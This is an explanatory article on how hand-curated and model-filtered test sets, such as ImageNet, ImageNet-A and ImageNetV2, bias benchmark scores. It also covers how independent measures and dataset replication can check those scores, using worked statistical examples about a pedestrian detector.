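# Validating curated evaluation image sets and safety case libraries against independent measures

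## What a curated test set claims, and what counts as an independent check

A curated set is a collection of test examples that people chose from a larger pool, either by hand or with filters they designed. Developers run an AI system on the set, compare its outputs with labellers' answers, and report the share it gets right. Such sets exist for image classifiers, chatbots and driverless cars, and researchers usually call a set and its scoring rule together a benchmark. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in assessing high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

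### Why people choose examples by hand

Testers usually curate a test set because the events they care about are rare. A child who runs into the road from behind a parked van may appear once in months of driving video, so a random draw of 1,000 frames would almost certainly miss the event, and somebody has to search for it. Testers also curate to limit cost. Running a single language model through HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, can cost $9,337 in usage fees, according to a 2022 figure that Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) cite in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, and testers must also pay human graders when no program can mark the answers. Curators also want clean labels. If three people cannot agree whether a smudge at eighty metres is a pedestrian or a post, curators tend to drop the image because it is awkward to score.

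These are good reasons, but they all make the set unlike the pool. The selection mechanism is the rule or habit that decides which candidates enter the set, and curators can import one without noticing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a language model handles large numbers.

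A score can support two different statements. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls them benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the fixed questions in the set, and generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy can be counted directly, but generalized accuracy has to be inferred for a target population, meaning all the inputs the tester wants to draw a conclusion about. Almost everyone who reads a score makes that inference, though it is less well supported than the count. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions when the same data do not show a significant difference between them on the wider universe.

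### A thousand street images

Suppose a company wants to equip its delivery vans with a pedestrian detector, software that marks people in camera images. Its staff pick 1,000 street images from the vans' recordings and label them. The detector gets 900 right, meaning it marks everyone in the image and nothing else. The target population is every image the vans' cameras will record in service.

Representativeness is how closely the proportions in the set match those in the target population. Suppose the vans do half their driving after dark, but the staff preferred clear pictures and chose 800 daytime images and 200 night images. The detector is right on 95% of the day images and 70% of the night images, so it gets 760 plus 140 of the 1,000 right, a score of 90%. With equal numbers of day and night images, it would score 82.5%. The staff's selection raised the score by 7.5 points, even though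 every label is correct and nobody meant to inflate the result.

The company could correct this problem because it knows its drivers' hours, but it probably does not know how often its vans encounter crowds, wet roads or people under umbrellas. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that if the distribution of a population is unknown, nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of it.

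Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of input that appear in the set, however rare they are. If the company's engineers list 40 kinds of encounter, from wheelchair users to children partly hidden by a parked car, and the set has at least one image of 34 of them, its coverage is 85%. Improving coverage often makes a set less representative, since 20 wheelchair users in 1,000 images may be many times their true share on the road. Including them is fine as long as nobody reads the overall score as a forecast of performance on the road. People use the word "representative" for both properties, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) sensibly recommends that people avoid using the word alone and state the sampling method, the purpose and the target population.

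Coverage also depends on the list of kinds it is measured against. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, accounted for 61.6% of the relevant material. No questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A benchmark maker whose list left out those three capabilities could have reported full coverage.

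Reliability is how far repeated labelling or measurement gives the same answer, and validity is how far a label or score reflects what people take it to reflect. If the company's instructions do not mention riders of electric scooters, every labeller may leave them out, and a second round of labelling will leave them out again. The labels are then highly reliable but invalid for scooter riders. Statistics on agreement between labellers measure only reliability, and even these are scarce for images. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets presented as diverse by their makers, and found such statistics only for text.

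A score can lack validity even when all the labels are right. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. In most of the positive images the patient already had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the tube. Once researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The van company would have the same problem if most of the pedestrians in its images stood on zebra crossings and the detector had learned to look for stripes. The form of a question matters too. Batalis (2026) illustrates this in *What Did We Actually Measure?* by noting that naming the capital of Laos unprompted is a different task from picking it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane.

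### What the margin of error leaves out

A careful tester attaches a margin of error to the 90%, usually a binomial confidence interval when scores are right or wrong. With n independent images and a share p correct, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, as Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For the vans, √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) is about 0.0095, which gives 90% plus or minus about 1.9 points, or 88.1% to 91.9%. The 95% means that if the tester repeatedly drew a fresh random 1,000 images and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true figure for the pool.

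That guarantee depends on the examples being independent and random. Examples that come in groups are not independent. Frames from one drive, for instance, share the same weather and often the same pedestrian. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. In the extreme case, where the company's 1,000 images came from 50 drives and the detector got either every image in a drive right or every one wrong, the set would effectively hold only 50 observations and the margin of error would be 8.3 points.

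A formula can correct the margin of error for grouping if the tester knows the groups, but no such formula corrects for biased selection. The lower end of the interval for the vans is 88.1%, far above the 82.5% that the detector would achieve in service. If the staff collected 10,000 images in the same four-to-one mix, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points, but the estimate would still be wrong by the same amount.

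Kawano and colleagues produced this effect with real data. They used PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true averages were known. They drew samples that included rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, then estimated satisfaction as if the samples were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. Kawano and colleagues quote the statistician Xiao-Li Meng: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Detecting the bias requires information from outside the sample, because the labels in the sample don't describe the examples left out.

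### Three conditions for an independent measure

An independent measure is a measurement that played no part in choosing or labelling the examples, comes from a different instrument or source, and does not share the labels' likely errors. It might be a temperature reading, the time viewers need to recognise an object, or a file of crash reports.

Suppose the van company found its images by running an older detector over the recordings and keeping the frames in which that detector marked a person. Checking the finished labels against the older detector would show very high agreement, because the pedestrians it missed never entered the set. Some makers of language-model benchmarks similarly give candidate questions to a panel of models and drop those that too many of the models answer correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that counting a model's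 own answers in this filtering can lower its score on the remaining questions but never raise it, as long as the same answers are used for scoring. When the other models' answers leave a question at the threshold, the question stays if this model fails it and is dropped if this model answers it correctly. The panel's scores are therefore not independent evidence of how hard the questions are.

An independent check must use a different instrument or source, which rules out many common checks. A second team of labellers working from the same pictures will miss a man whom the camera lost in the glare of headlights. A lidar, which measures distances with a laser, might detect him. Tests can also agree because they share a format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that measures of one trait by different methods should agree, and should agree better than measures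 of different traits. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts that logic to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with a common design, such as the same answer format, produced more similar rankings of the models than benchmarks with a common subject did. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

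Even a different instrument may share the labels' errors. The lidar is mounted on the same van as the camera, so a child behind a lorry is hidden from both. Written records have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues discuss a collection of 11 million photographs whose makers inferred each picture's country from its caption, using software that picks out place names. This method can mislabel pictures because "Georgia" can be a US state or a country. A separate catalogue of photo locations would contain the same mistakes if its compilers had also worked from the captions.

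Suppose that for 5% of a set of 1,000 images, the labels are wrong about whether a pedestrian is present, and that the check is also wrong for 5%. If the errors are independent, the labels and the check are both wrong on two or three images, and they agree on 90.5% of the set. If the errors fall on the same images, the labels and the check agree on all 1,000, and 50 mistakes go unnoticed. So perfect agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because it also occurs when the check makes the same mistakes.

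A fairly poor instrument can therefore be a useful check if its errors are separate from the labelers' errors. A thermal camera works poorly on hot evenings, when the pavement is as warm as skin, but it is not affected by dark clothing, which makes people hard for labelers to see in night pictures. Nobody observes the errors directly, so the argument that they are separate is usually based on how each instrument works, and it is seldom conclusive.

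Disagreement between measures also needs interpreting. NIST compared question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with difficulty estimated from the answers of 22 language models, and found only a weak relationship. The writers may have misjudged their questions, or different questions may be hard for people and for models, in which case the models' results can't test the writers' ratings.

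### Two meanings of "safety case"

In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Testers sometimes use the term for a single example that bears on safety, such as a cyclist swerving around an open car door, but "test case" or "scenario" is a better name for the example. A scenario library is a stored collection of situations, usually in traffic, and a safety case library is a collection of whole arguments or of reusable templates for them.

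Scenario libraries and safety case libraries raise the same questions because people chose the contents of both. Compilers of a scenario library can store only what they recorded or thought of. Compilers of a safety case library depend on the arguments that companies agreed to publish, which are presumably not the weakest ones. A gap in coverage means a missing kind of traffic situation in a scenario library and a missing hazard in a safety case library. An engineer who vouches for a template she helped choose is no more independent than the older detector was. Records of actual accidents may serve as an outside check on either kind of library. A safety case for a driverless car may also cite results from a scenario library, and any skew in the scenarios then passes into the argument.

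### How often the checks are missing

The best figures come from Bean and colleagues, who had 29 experts read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% took all their items from whatever datasets were readily available. Only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. About half the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, but an article could meet this standard just by pointing out that its tasks came from real work. Fewer (31.2%) compared their results with a more realistic setting. These percentages are rough, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately.

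Eriksson and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, conducted a broader review of about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, in fields from computer science to sociology. They sorted the criticisms of benchmarks into nine groups, including poor documentation, narrow scope, commercial pressure and the gaming of scores. One study they reviewed examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four supplied scripts for replicating the results. Because the researchers followed citations outward from one critical article and kept papers mainly about the flaws of benchmarks, their review is useful for identifying what can go wrong but not for estimating how often it does.

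Safety tests do not seem to be any better. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently, which may mean that their developers understood the concept differently. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with only five developers of safety benchmarks, who described trouble getting raters to agree and uncertainty about what to do when results may not hold outside the test.

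A score can be right even if nobody has checked it independently. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks for tasks such as search and recommendation. Seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the population they were drawn from, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. For one benchmark, which tests predicting links between word meanings, Li could recover the missing 63% from the original dictionary, a kind of source most benchmark users don't have. Li then compared 15 pairs of models with and without the missing data. One pair changed order on the main accuracy measure, and that reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the missing words so that they resembled the retained ones in number of links.

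## How choosing images by hand changes what a test measures

The van company could correct for its surplus of daytime pictures because it knew its drivers' hours. Most selection is harder to correct because it depends on details nobody records, such as how clearly a person stands out from the background. Probability notation helps distinguish the images a tester wants from those in the curated set.

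### Selection as conditioning

Let Y be the class of an image, such as "pedestrian" or "dragonfly", and let X be the image itself. The tester wants images drawn from p(X|Y), the distribution of all images of that class in the target population. Let S equal 1 for each image the curators choose and 0 for the rest. Their set then contains draws from p(X|Y, S=1), the distribution of images of the class given that somebody chose them. Bayes' rule connects the two:

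p(x|y, S=1) = p(x|y) × P(S=1|x, y) / P(S=1|y)

The fraction is the chance that curators choose this image divided by the average chance for its class. If they keep 1% of blurred dragonflies and 10% of dragonflies overall, blurred images will be one-tenth as common among the dragonflies in the set as among those in the pool. The two distributions are equal only when every image of a class has the same chance of selection. A random draw of 50 images per class meets that condition, although it may not reflect how common the classes are.

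Choosing images by hand biases an accuracy score only if an image's chance of selection is correlated with whether the model gets it right. Let c be 1 when the model is right about an image and 0 when it is wrong, and let s be the image's chance of selection. Measured accuracy minus true accuracy then equals Cov(c, s) divided by the average of s. A curator's preference for red cars over blue ones doesn't bias the score if the model is equally accurate on both. The score is too high if curators favor features that make images easier for the model, and too low if they favor features that make images harder. Because the covariance can differ between models, selection can also change which model scores higher.

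### Keeping images on which labellers agree

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million web images in 1,000 classes, was for years the standard test for image classifiers. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how its makers queried several search engines with each class's name and synonyms, then showed the results in a grid to paid workers on the site Mechanical Turk. The workers clicked on every picture that contained an object of the named class, and the makers kept only pictures with a "convincing majority" of clicks. Anything that made the object hard to recognise therefore reduced the picture's chance of selection.

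Removing images that labellers get wrong can raise a model's score substantially. Suppose half the images in a pool are easy and half are hard. Each labeller is right on 95% of the easy images and 50% of the hard ones, and the model under test is right on 95% and 60%. The model's accuracy on the whole pool is 77.5%. The curators keep only the images that three labellers all get right. If the labellers' and model's errors are all independent within each half, the probability of keeping an easy image is 0.95³, or 0.857, and the probability of keeping a hard one is 0.5³, or 0.125. Easy images therefore make up 87.3% of the filtered set, and the model scores 0.873 × 95% + 0.127 × 60%, or about 90.5%. If the model tends to fail on the same images as the labellers within each half, its score rises further.

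Filtering can also change how models rank. A second model that is right on 90% of both easy and hard images scores 90% before and after filtering. It scores 12.5 points higher than the first model on the pool but half a point lower on the filtered set.

Real curators can see whether labellers agree but not whether they are right. With 1,000 classes, three people seldom pick the same wrong one, so the calculation barely changes. But on a yes-or-no question, three labellers who are guessing agree on the wrong answer as often as on the right one. In the example, about 11% of the labels on the images kept would be wrong, and the model would score 84.8%. That is closer to 77.5%, but only because the wrong labels cancel part of the selection error.

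Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, tested this kind of filtering on EuroCity Persons, a set of street images for pedestrian detectors. They gave each marked figure an ambiguity score based on how annotators would answer "is this a human being?" The score is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer, and 1 when the answers split evenly between yes and no or nobody can tell. With six votes for yes, two for no and two for "can't tell", the score is 0.6. The published data had only final labels, so they used a model to estimate the votes. When they removed the most ambiguous figures from the test images, every performance measure improved for both detectors they had trained.

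The ambiguity cut-off of 0.65 disproportionately removes people who are partly behind something, whom a driver would least like a detector to miss. Ambiguity rose with occlusion, and the share of people tagged as more than 80% hidden peaked at a score of 0.79. Some pruning is still reasonable where nobody can tell the right answer. But a company that prunes its test set should report how many images it dropped and what they had in common, because the score then measures detection only of people whom labellers can easily see.

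### Keeping images that defeat a model

Some curators keep only images that a chosen model gets wrong, a method called adversarial filtering. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used it to build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. They downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. If either version classified any crop correctly, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they deleted the picture. They then limited each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 pictures, and picked clear images of a single class by eye. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads shrank to 8,925 after the ResNet-50 filter, to 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and to 80 after the manual selection.

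The main argument for collecting images that a classifier gets wrong is that it finds failures efficiently and that other classifiers often share them. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. People can recognize most of the pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students were right about 90% of the time. They also found patterns in the failures that a developer could act on. Classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels, and they mistook a swimming alligator for a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel depending on the frame. A random sample of the same size would have contained far fewer of these mistakes.

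The scores themselves are much harder to interpret. A 2% score doesn't mean that a classifier fails on 98% of the photographs it will meet, because the curators deleted nearly all the ones it would have got right. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a clear example in *ImageNet-D*. They used an image generator to place objects against odd backgrounds, such as a bench in a swimming pool, or give them odd textures and materials. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, was right on 94% to 96% of the generated pictures. The researchers then kept only the pictures that four models, three of them versions of CLIP, all got wrong, which left 4,835 after human checks. A version of CLIP that wasn't used for the filtering scored 21.9% on these, compared with 68.0% on ImageNet.

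That fall may not be due to the strange backgrounds, because the filter can produce a collapse without them. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to ordinary ImageNet pictures, the same CLIP version scored 11.1% on those that survived. Their scores for chatbots that accept images need similar care. Each chatbot chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that CLIP had rated highest, so random guessing would score about 50%, and one chatbot, LLaVa, scored 49.7%.

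### Fairness to the model used as a filter

A set of this kind also puts the filtering model at a disadvantage to its competitors. Suppose the curators take the pool of easy and hard images described above and keep only the images that the first model gets wrong. That model then scores zero, while a second model that matches its accuracy on each half but makes independent errors scores 63.9%. The two models are equally accurate on the full pool, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of filter.

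*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 classifiers on several test sets, including ImageNet-A. On sets that had not been filtered with a model, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on the new set well, and the relationship was close to a straight line on the paper's adjusted scale. On ImageNet-A, the line bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Models below that point score near chance, and models above it improve steeply. Taori and colleagues attribute the bend to the use of ResNet-50 to filter the images, so a jump in score on ImageNet-A may partly show that a model avoids ResNet-50's particular mistakes.

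Some of those mistakes had little to do with unusual objects. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) raised ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% just by enlarging each picture and cropping it to the centre. They warn that improvements on the set may come from learning to zoom in rather than from recognising objects in odd forms. Newer models classify most of the images correctly. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists five image encoders, which convert pictures into a form a larger model can use, with scores between 69.3% and 87.3%.

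The most systematic evidence on fairness comes from text. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language tests with each of 18 models, then scored all 18 on every filtered version. Filtering with stronger models generally made the tests harder for all 18. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed depending on which model did the filtering. When the filtering model and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always fell several places and never rose.

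Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more items on which human annotators disagreed. These items may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy against a single label doesn't distinguish these cases. Hendrycks and colleagues removed unclear pictures by hand for this reason, but this added a second filter that favours images people find easy.

Using a panel of models instead of one reduces the unfairness but does not remove it. Li measured how many points a model loses on a filtered test because its own answers helped to choose the questions. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the loss was 4.07 points with a panel of eight and 0.39 points with a panel of 96. Members of a panel of eight also lost 1.24 points when they answered the same tasks in a different prompt format, although those answers had not been used in the filtering. When half of an eight-model panel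 came from one family, the family's models outside the panel lost about 0.66 points relative to comparable models.

Some curators try to keep the filtering models separate from the tested models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, includes a set of questions that none of its open-weight filter models (models anyone can download) answered correctly, and uses them to evaluate proprietary models. The paper says this makes the filtering unbiased, which seems too strong given Li's result about related models, though the remaining effect may be small. The bias can also help the filtering models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety test, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused. Since refusing is the safe response, those families could gain an advantage. To check for this, the paper compared 15 models from the five families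 with three general-purpose models from outside them. Li recommends that benchmark makers name the filtering models, state the filtering rule, and report results for those models and their relatives separately, which would take almost no effort.

### Choosing by caption without looking at the image

The third mechanism is meant to keep the image from influencing the choice. Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, asked what ImageNet would look like if its makers had selected pictures by caption alone. If T is the caption and selection S depends only on T, then once the caption is known, learning that a picture was selected gives no further information about it. Shirali and Hardt call the caption an information bottleneck. A caption such as "a dragonfly in our garden" gives little information about the light, the angle or the size of the insect, so selecting on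 it should leave the distribution of selected images in a class, p(X|Y, S=1), close to that of all images in the class, p(X|Y).

LAIONet contains 822,000 images in 915 ImageNet classes, drawn from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web pictures with accompanying text. A search for captions containing a name or synonym of an ImageNet class left 21 million pictures. Because a name can have several meanings ("puma" on the web usually refers to the shoe brand), CLIP was then used to turn each caption, and each class's name and definition, into a list of numbers. Captions were kept if their similarity to the class was at least 0.82, the highest threshold that still covered most classes. Further filters removed pictures that matched several classes, were marked unsafe, or contained the class name as written text.

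Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet when every class counted equally. When Shirali and Hardt weighted the classes by how often they occur in LAIONet, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity of every pair of images within each class, and found that LAIONet's images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost two-thirds of the classes. The classifiers did worst in the classes where LAIONet was more varied, which suggests that ImageNet's makers kept a narrow, typical range of pictures.

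Wrong labels could also produce this pattern. If a caption mentions a dragonfly that isn't in the picture, the class will look more varied and classifiers will appear to make more mistakes. Shirali and Hardt argue against this explanation by noting that CLIP's own accuracy differs by only 2% between the two sets. That is weak evidence, because CLIP also matched the captions to the classes. LAION's makers had also used CLIP to discard pictures that fitted their text poorly, so the pool had already been filtered by image content. Shirali and Hardt repeated the caption matching with MPNet, a text-only language model, and accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points. This rules out CLIP's caption matching as the sole cause, but it doesn't rule out mislabelled pictures.

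### Three experiments on ImageNet's selection

Differences between two image sets don't show what caused them, so Shirali and Hardt ran three experiments to test whether the images' content had influenced selection into ImageNet. The first used ImageNetV2, a later rebuild of ImageNet's test set. It comes in three versions with different average selection frequencies (0.73, 0.85 and 0.93). Selection frequency is the share of labellers who say an image shows the object named by its label. The images in the 0.73 version were the most varied and resembled LAIONet's. As the average rose, the images became less varied and closer to ImageNet's.

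For the second experiment, they used the original titles, descriptions and tags that other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's images. If the images had been selected from this text alone, the text should indicate each image's class. Most texts did, but a substantial minority fitted their class poorly, and for those an average of at least 5% of the other classes fitted better. It is hard to see how anyone could have chosen these images for their class from the text alone.

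In the third experiment, they took each recovered text and looked for the LAION picture with the most similar caption. If only text had mattered, pictures with near-identical text would have been about equally varied in both collections. But the LAION pictures were significantly more varied in almost 70% of the classes.

The first experiment is the most convincing because it varies how strictly the labellers chose images within one rebuilding project. The other two depend on the recovered texts, which may leave out words that the search engines used, and many of those texts had no close match in LAION. The third also compares photographs from Flickr with pictures from the whole web, which may be more varied for other reasons. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the labellers' choices from that of the search engines, which may also have used visual features. Together, they are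 good evidence that the look of the images affected selection, but they don't show how much of the 5-to-12-point fall this explains.

Shirali and Hardt advise curators who want variety to choose candidates from a short description instead of the full image. This introduces another bias, because people tend to caption what they meant to photograph. A picture of a pond with a dragonfly in one corner is probably captioned "our pond", so a search for dragonflies will miss it. The van company has no captions, but it could draw frames at random from each hour and district in its driving logs, before anyone looks at them. That would give a fairer estimate of accuracy on the road. The staff would still need a hand-picked set for rare events and should report the results from that set separately.

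## Rebuilding a test set to see whether its scores hold

If the van company suspects that its 90% score depends partly on the particular 1,000 images it used, it can collect another 1,000 by the same procedure and run the detector again, which researchers call dataset replication. Nobody could have tuned the detector to images that did not exist yet, so the new score is independent of the old one in that respect. But the company selects both sets the same way, so if staff again prefer clear daytime pictures, they will get the same misleading score of about 90%. A lower score is also hard to interpret, because the second set may differ from the first in ways nobody intended.

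### How Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set

By 2019, researchers had compared classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years, often adjusting a model's settings until its score rose. Some of the apparent progress might therefore have been only a better fit to those 50,000 images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

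For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues went back to Flickr, followed the original search process, and kept to photographs uploaded in a similar period. They showed the candidates to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with instructions taken from the original project, and at least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid also contained a few pictures from the old test set, so they could measure selection frequency for both old and new pictures.

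Many of the pictures Flickr returns for a search have little to do with it, so the difficulty of a new set depends heavily on which candidates its makers keep. Recht and colleagues estimated the distribution of selection frequencies among the old pictures in each class, then drew ten new pictures per class in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range. The researchers also removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand. The resulting 10,000 pictures, which are what people usually mean by ImageNetV2, had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old set.

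Every ImageNet model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test images. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When any of a model's top five guesses could count as correct, the best score fell from 96% to 90%, a drop Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. The models' ranking barely changed. Among the eight ImageNet models whose ranks appear in the main text, the largest shift was three places. A straight line fits the scores well, with new accuracy about 1.11 times old accuracy, minus 20.2 points. On CIFAR-10, scores dropped by 3 to 15 points and the slope was 1.69.

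### Three possible sources of the drop

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let D be the distribution from which the old pictures came and D′ the distribution from which the new ones came. Then

acc(old set) − acc(new set) = [acc(old set) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(new set)]

The first bracket, called the adaptivity gap, is the gain from tuning on the old pictures. The second is the effect of drawing a different kind of picture, and the third is chance in the new sample. Chance has little effect, because with 10,000 pictures the 95% interval is at most one percentage point either side. The other two effects are hard to separate because nobody can draw new pictures from D.

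The researchers argue against tuning as the cause of the drop in scores because newer models lost the least on the new pictures. Those models came from more rounds of adjustment on the old test set, so they should have lost the most if tuning were the cause.

Drops in percentage points aren't quite a fair way to compare classifiers, because one that is right 98% of the time has few borderline pictures to lose. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of difficulty, but warn that it should not pass for the true explanation. Each picture has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. If the chance of a right answer on a picture of difficulty τ is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the classifier's accuracy over the whole set is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Applying the inverse of Φ to every accuracy puts the scores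 on the probit scale, where a uniform rise in difficulty lowers every classifier's score by the same amount. The last column below applies this conversion to scores from Recht and colleagues.

| Test set | Classifier | Old score | New score | Drop in points | Drop on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best in the study | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
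| ImageNet | Best in the study | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

The two CIFAR-10 models in the table shifted by the same amount. Slightly harder images would produce this result, so the slope of 1.69 is poor evidence that better models are more robust. The equal shifts still count against overfitting that grows with each round of tuning, because the newest models would then have shifted most. The ImageNet results show at most a hint of that pattern. Recht and colleagues concede that neither result excludes a constant loss, in which any tuning on a test set produces about the same loss for every model.

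The researchers had direct evidence that the choice of pictures affects scores. From the same Flickr candidates they built two further sets, one from pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 and one from the most frequently selected pictures in each class. Compared with the old test set, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower on the first, 2.1 points higher on the second, and 11.8 points lower on the matched set. Changing the selection rule had moved average accuracy by nearly 14 points, so even a small error in measuring selection frequency could affect scores a great deal.

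### Why pictures matched at 0.7 were different

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found such an error. A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all possible labellers who would accept it. Ten labellers give only an estimate, which is too high for some pictures and too low for others. Although the estimate is right on average for any given picture, it is biased across the pictures that receive a given score.

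An invented example shows why. Suppose true frequencies in the old test set follow a Beta(8, 2) distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with a mean of 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8. Raw Flickr candidates, which nobody has screened, follow Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5. If k of n labellers accept a picture from a Beta(a, b) pool, its expected true frequency is (a + k)/(a + b + n). When seven of ten accept:

- for a picture from the old test set, (8 + 7)/(10 + 10) = 0.75;
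- for a Flickr candidate, (2 + 7)/(4 + 10) = 0.64.

A picture that scores 0.7 in the screened set tends to be a clear one that happened to get strict labellers, while a picture with the same score among the raw candidates is more often a mediocre one that happened to get lenient labellers. A curator who treats the two as equal is pairing pictures whose expected frequencies differ by almost 11 points. If 28 of 40 labellers accept each picture, the expected frequencies are 0.72 and 0.68, so the difference shrinks to under four points, but no finite number of labellers removes it.

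Engstrom and colleagues derive the effect on a whole set for a similar case, with a Beta(α, β) distribution for Flickr and Beta(α + 1, β) for the old set. After matching with n labellers, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the new set follows the old set's distribution, and the rest follows the distribution of unscreened Flickr images. With α = β = 2 and ten labellers, the unscreened share is 29%.

Recht and colleagues compared the two sets' average selection frequencies and found that the new set's was slightly higher, but they used the same answers used to select the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. Suppose you have a pile of coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. You flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads each time. The kept coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, and you can tell them apart only by flipping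 them again.

### Measuring again with 40 labellers

Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected fresh judgements. They mixed ImageNetV2 pictures with old ones in the same grids, so that workers could not tell which set a picture came from, and had 40 people judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new. The new pictures had seemed to lead by two points in the earlier figures, but here they trailed by 4.5. Both averages are well above the earlier ones, probably because this team paid more, admitted only workers with good records and put more suitable pictures in each grid. Those changes applied to both sets, so they are unlikely to have caused the gap.

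The original data contain the same bias. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five answers per candidate and held back the rest. The rebuilt set averaged 0.71 on the answers used to select it and 0.69 on those held back, while the old set averaged 0.71 on both. When they estimated frequencies from five labellers instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points. In a third experiment, they first discarded candidates that fewer than two of four held-back labellers had accepted, then matched as before. The new selection had nearly the same measured frequency as one from the full pool, yet models scored about three points higher on it. This is hard to explain unless the quality of the pool affects the selected set despite the matching.

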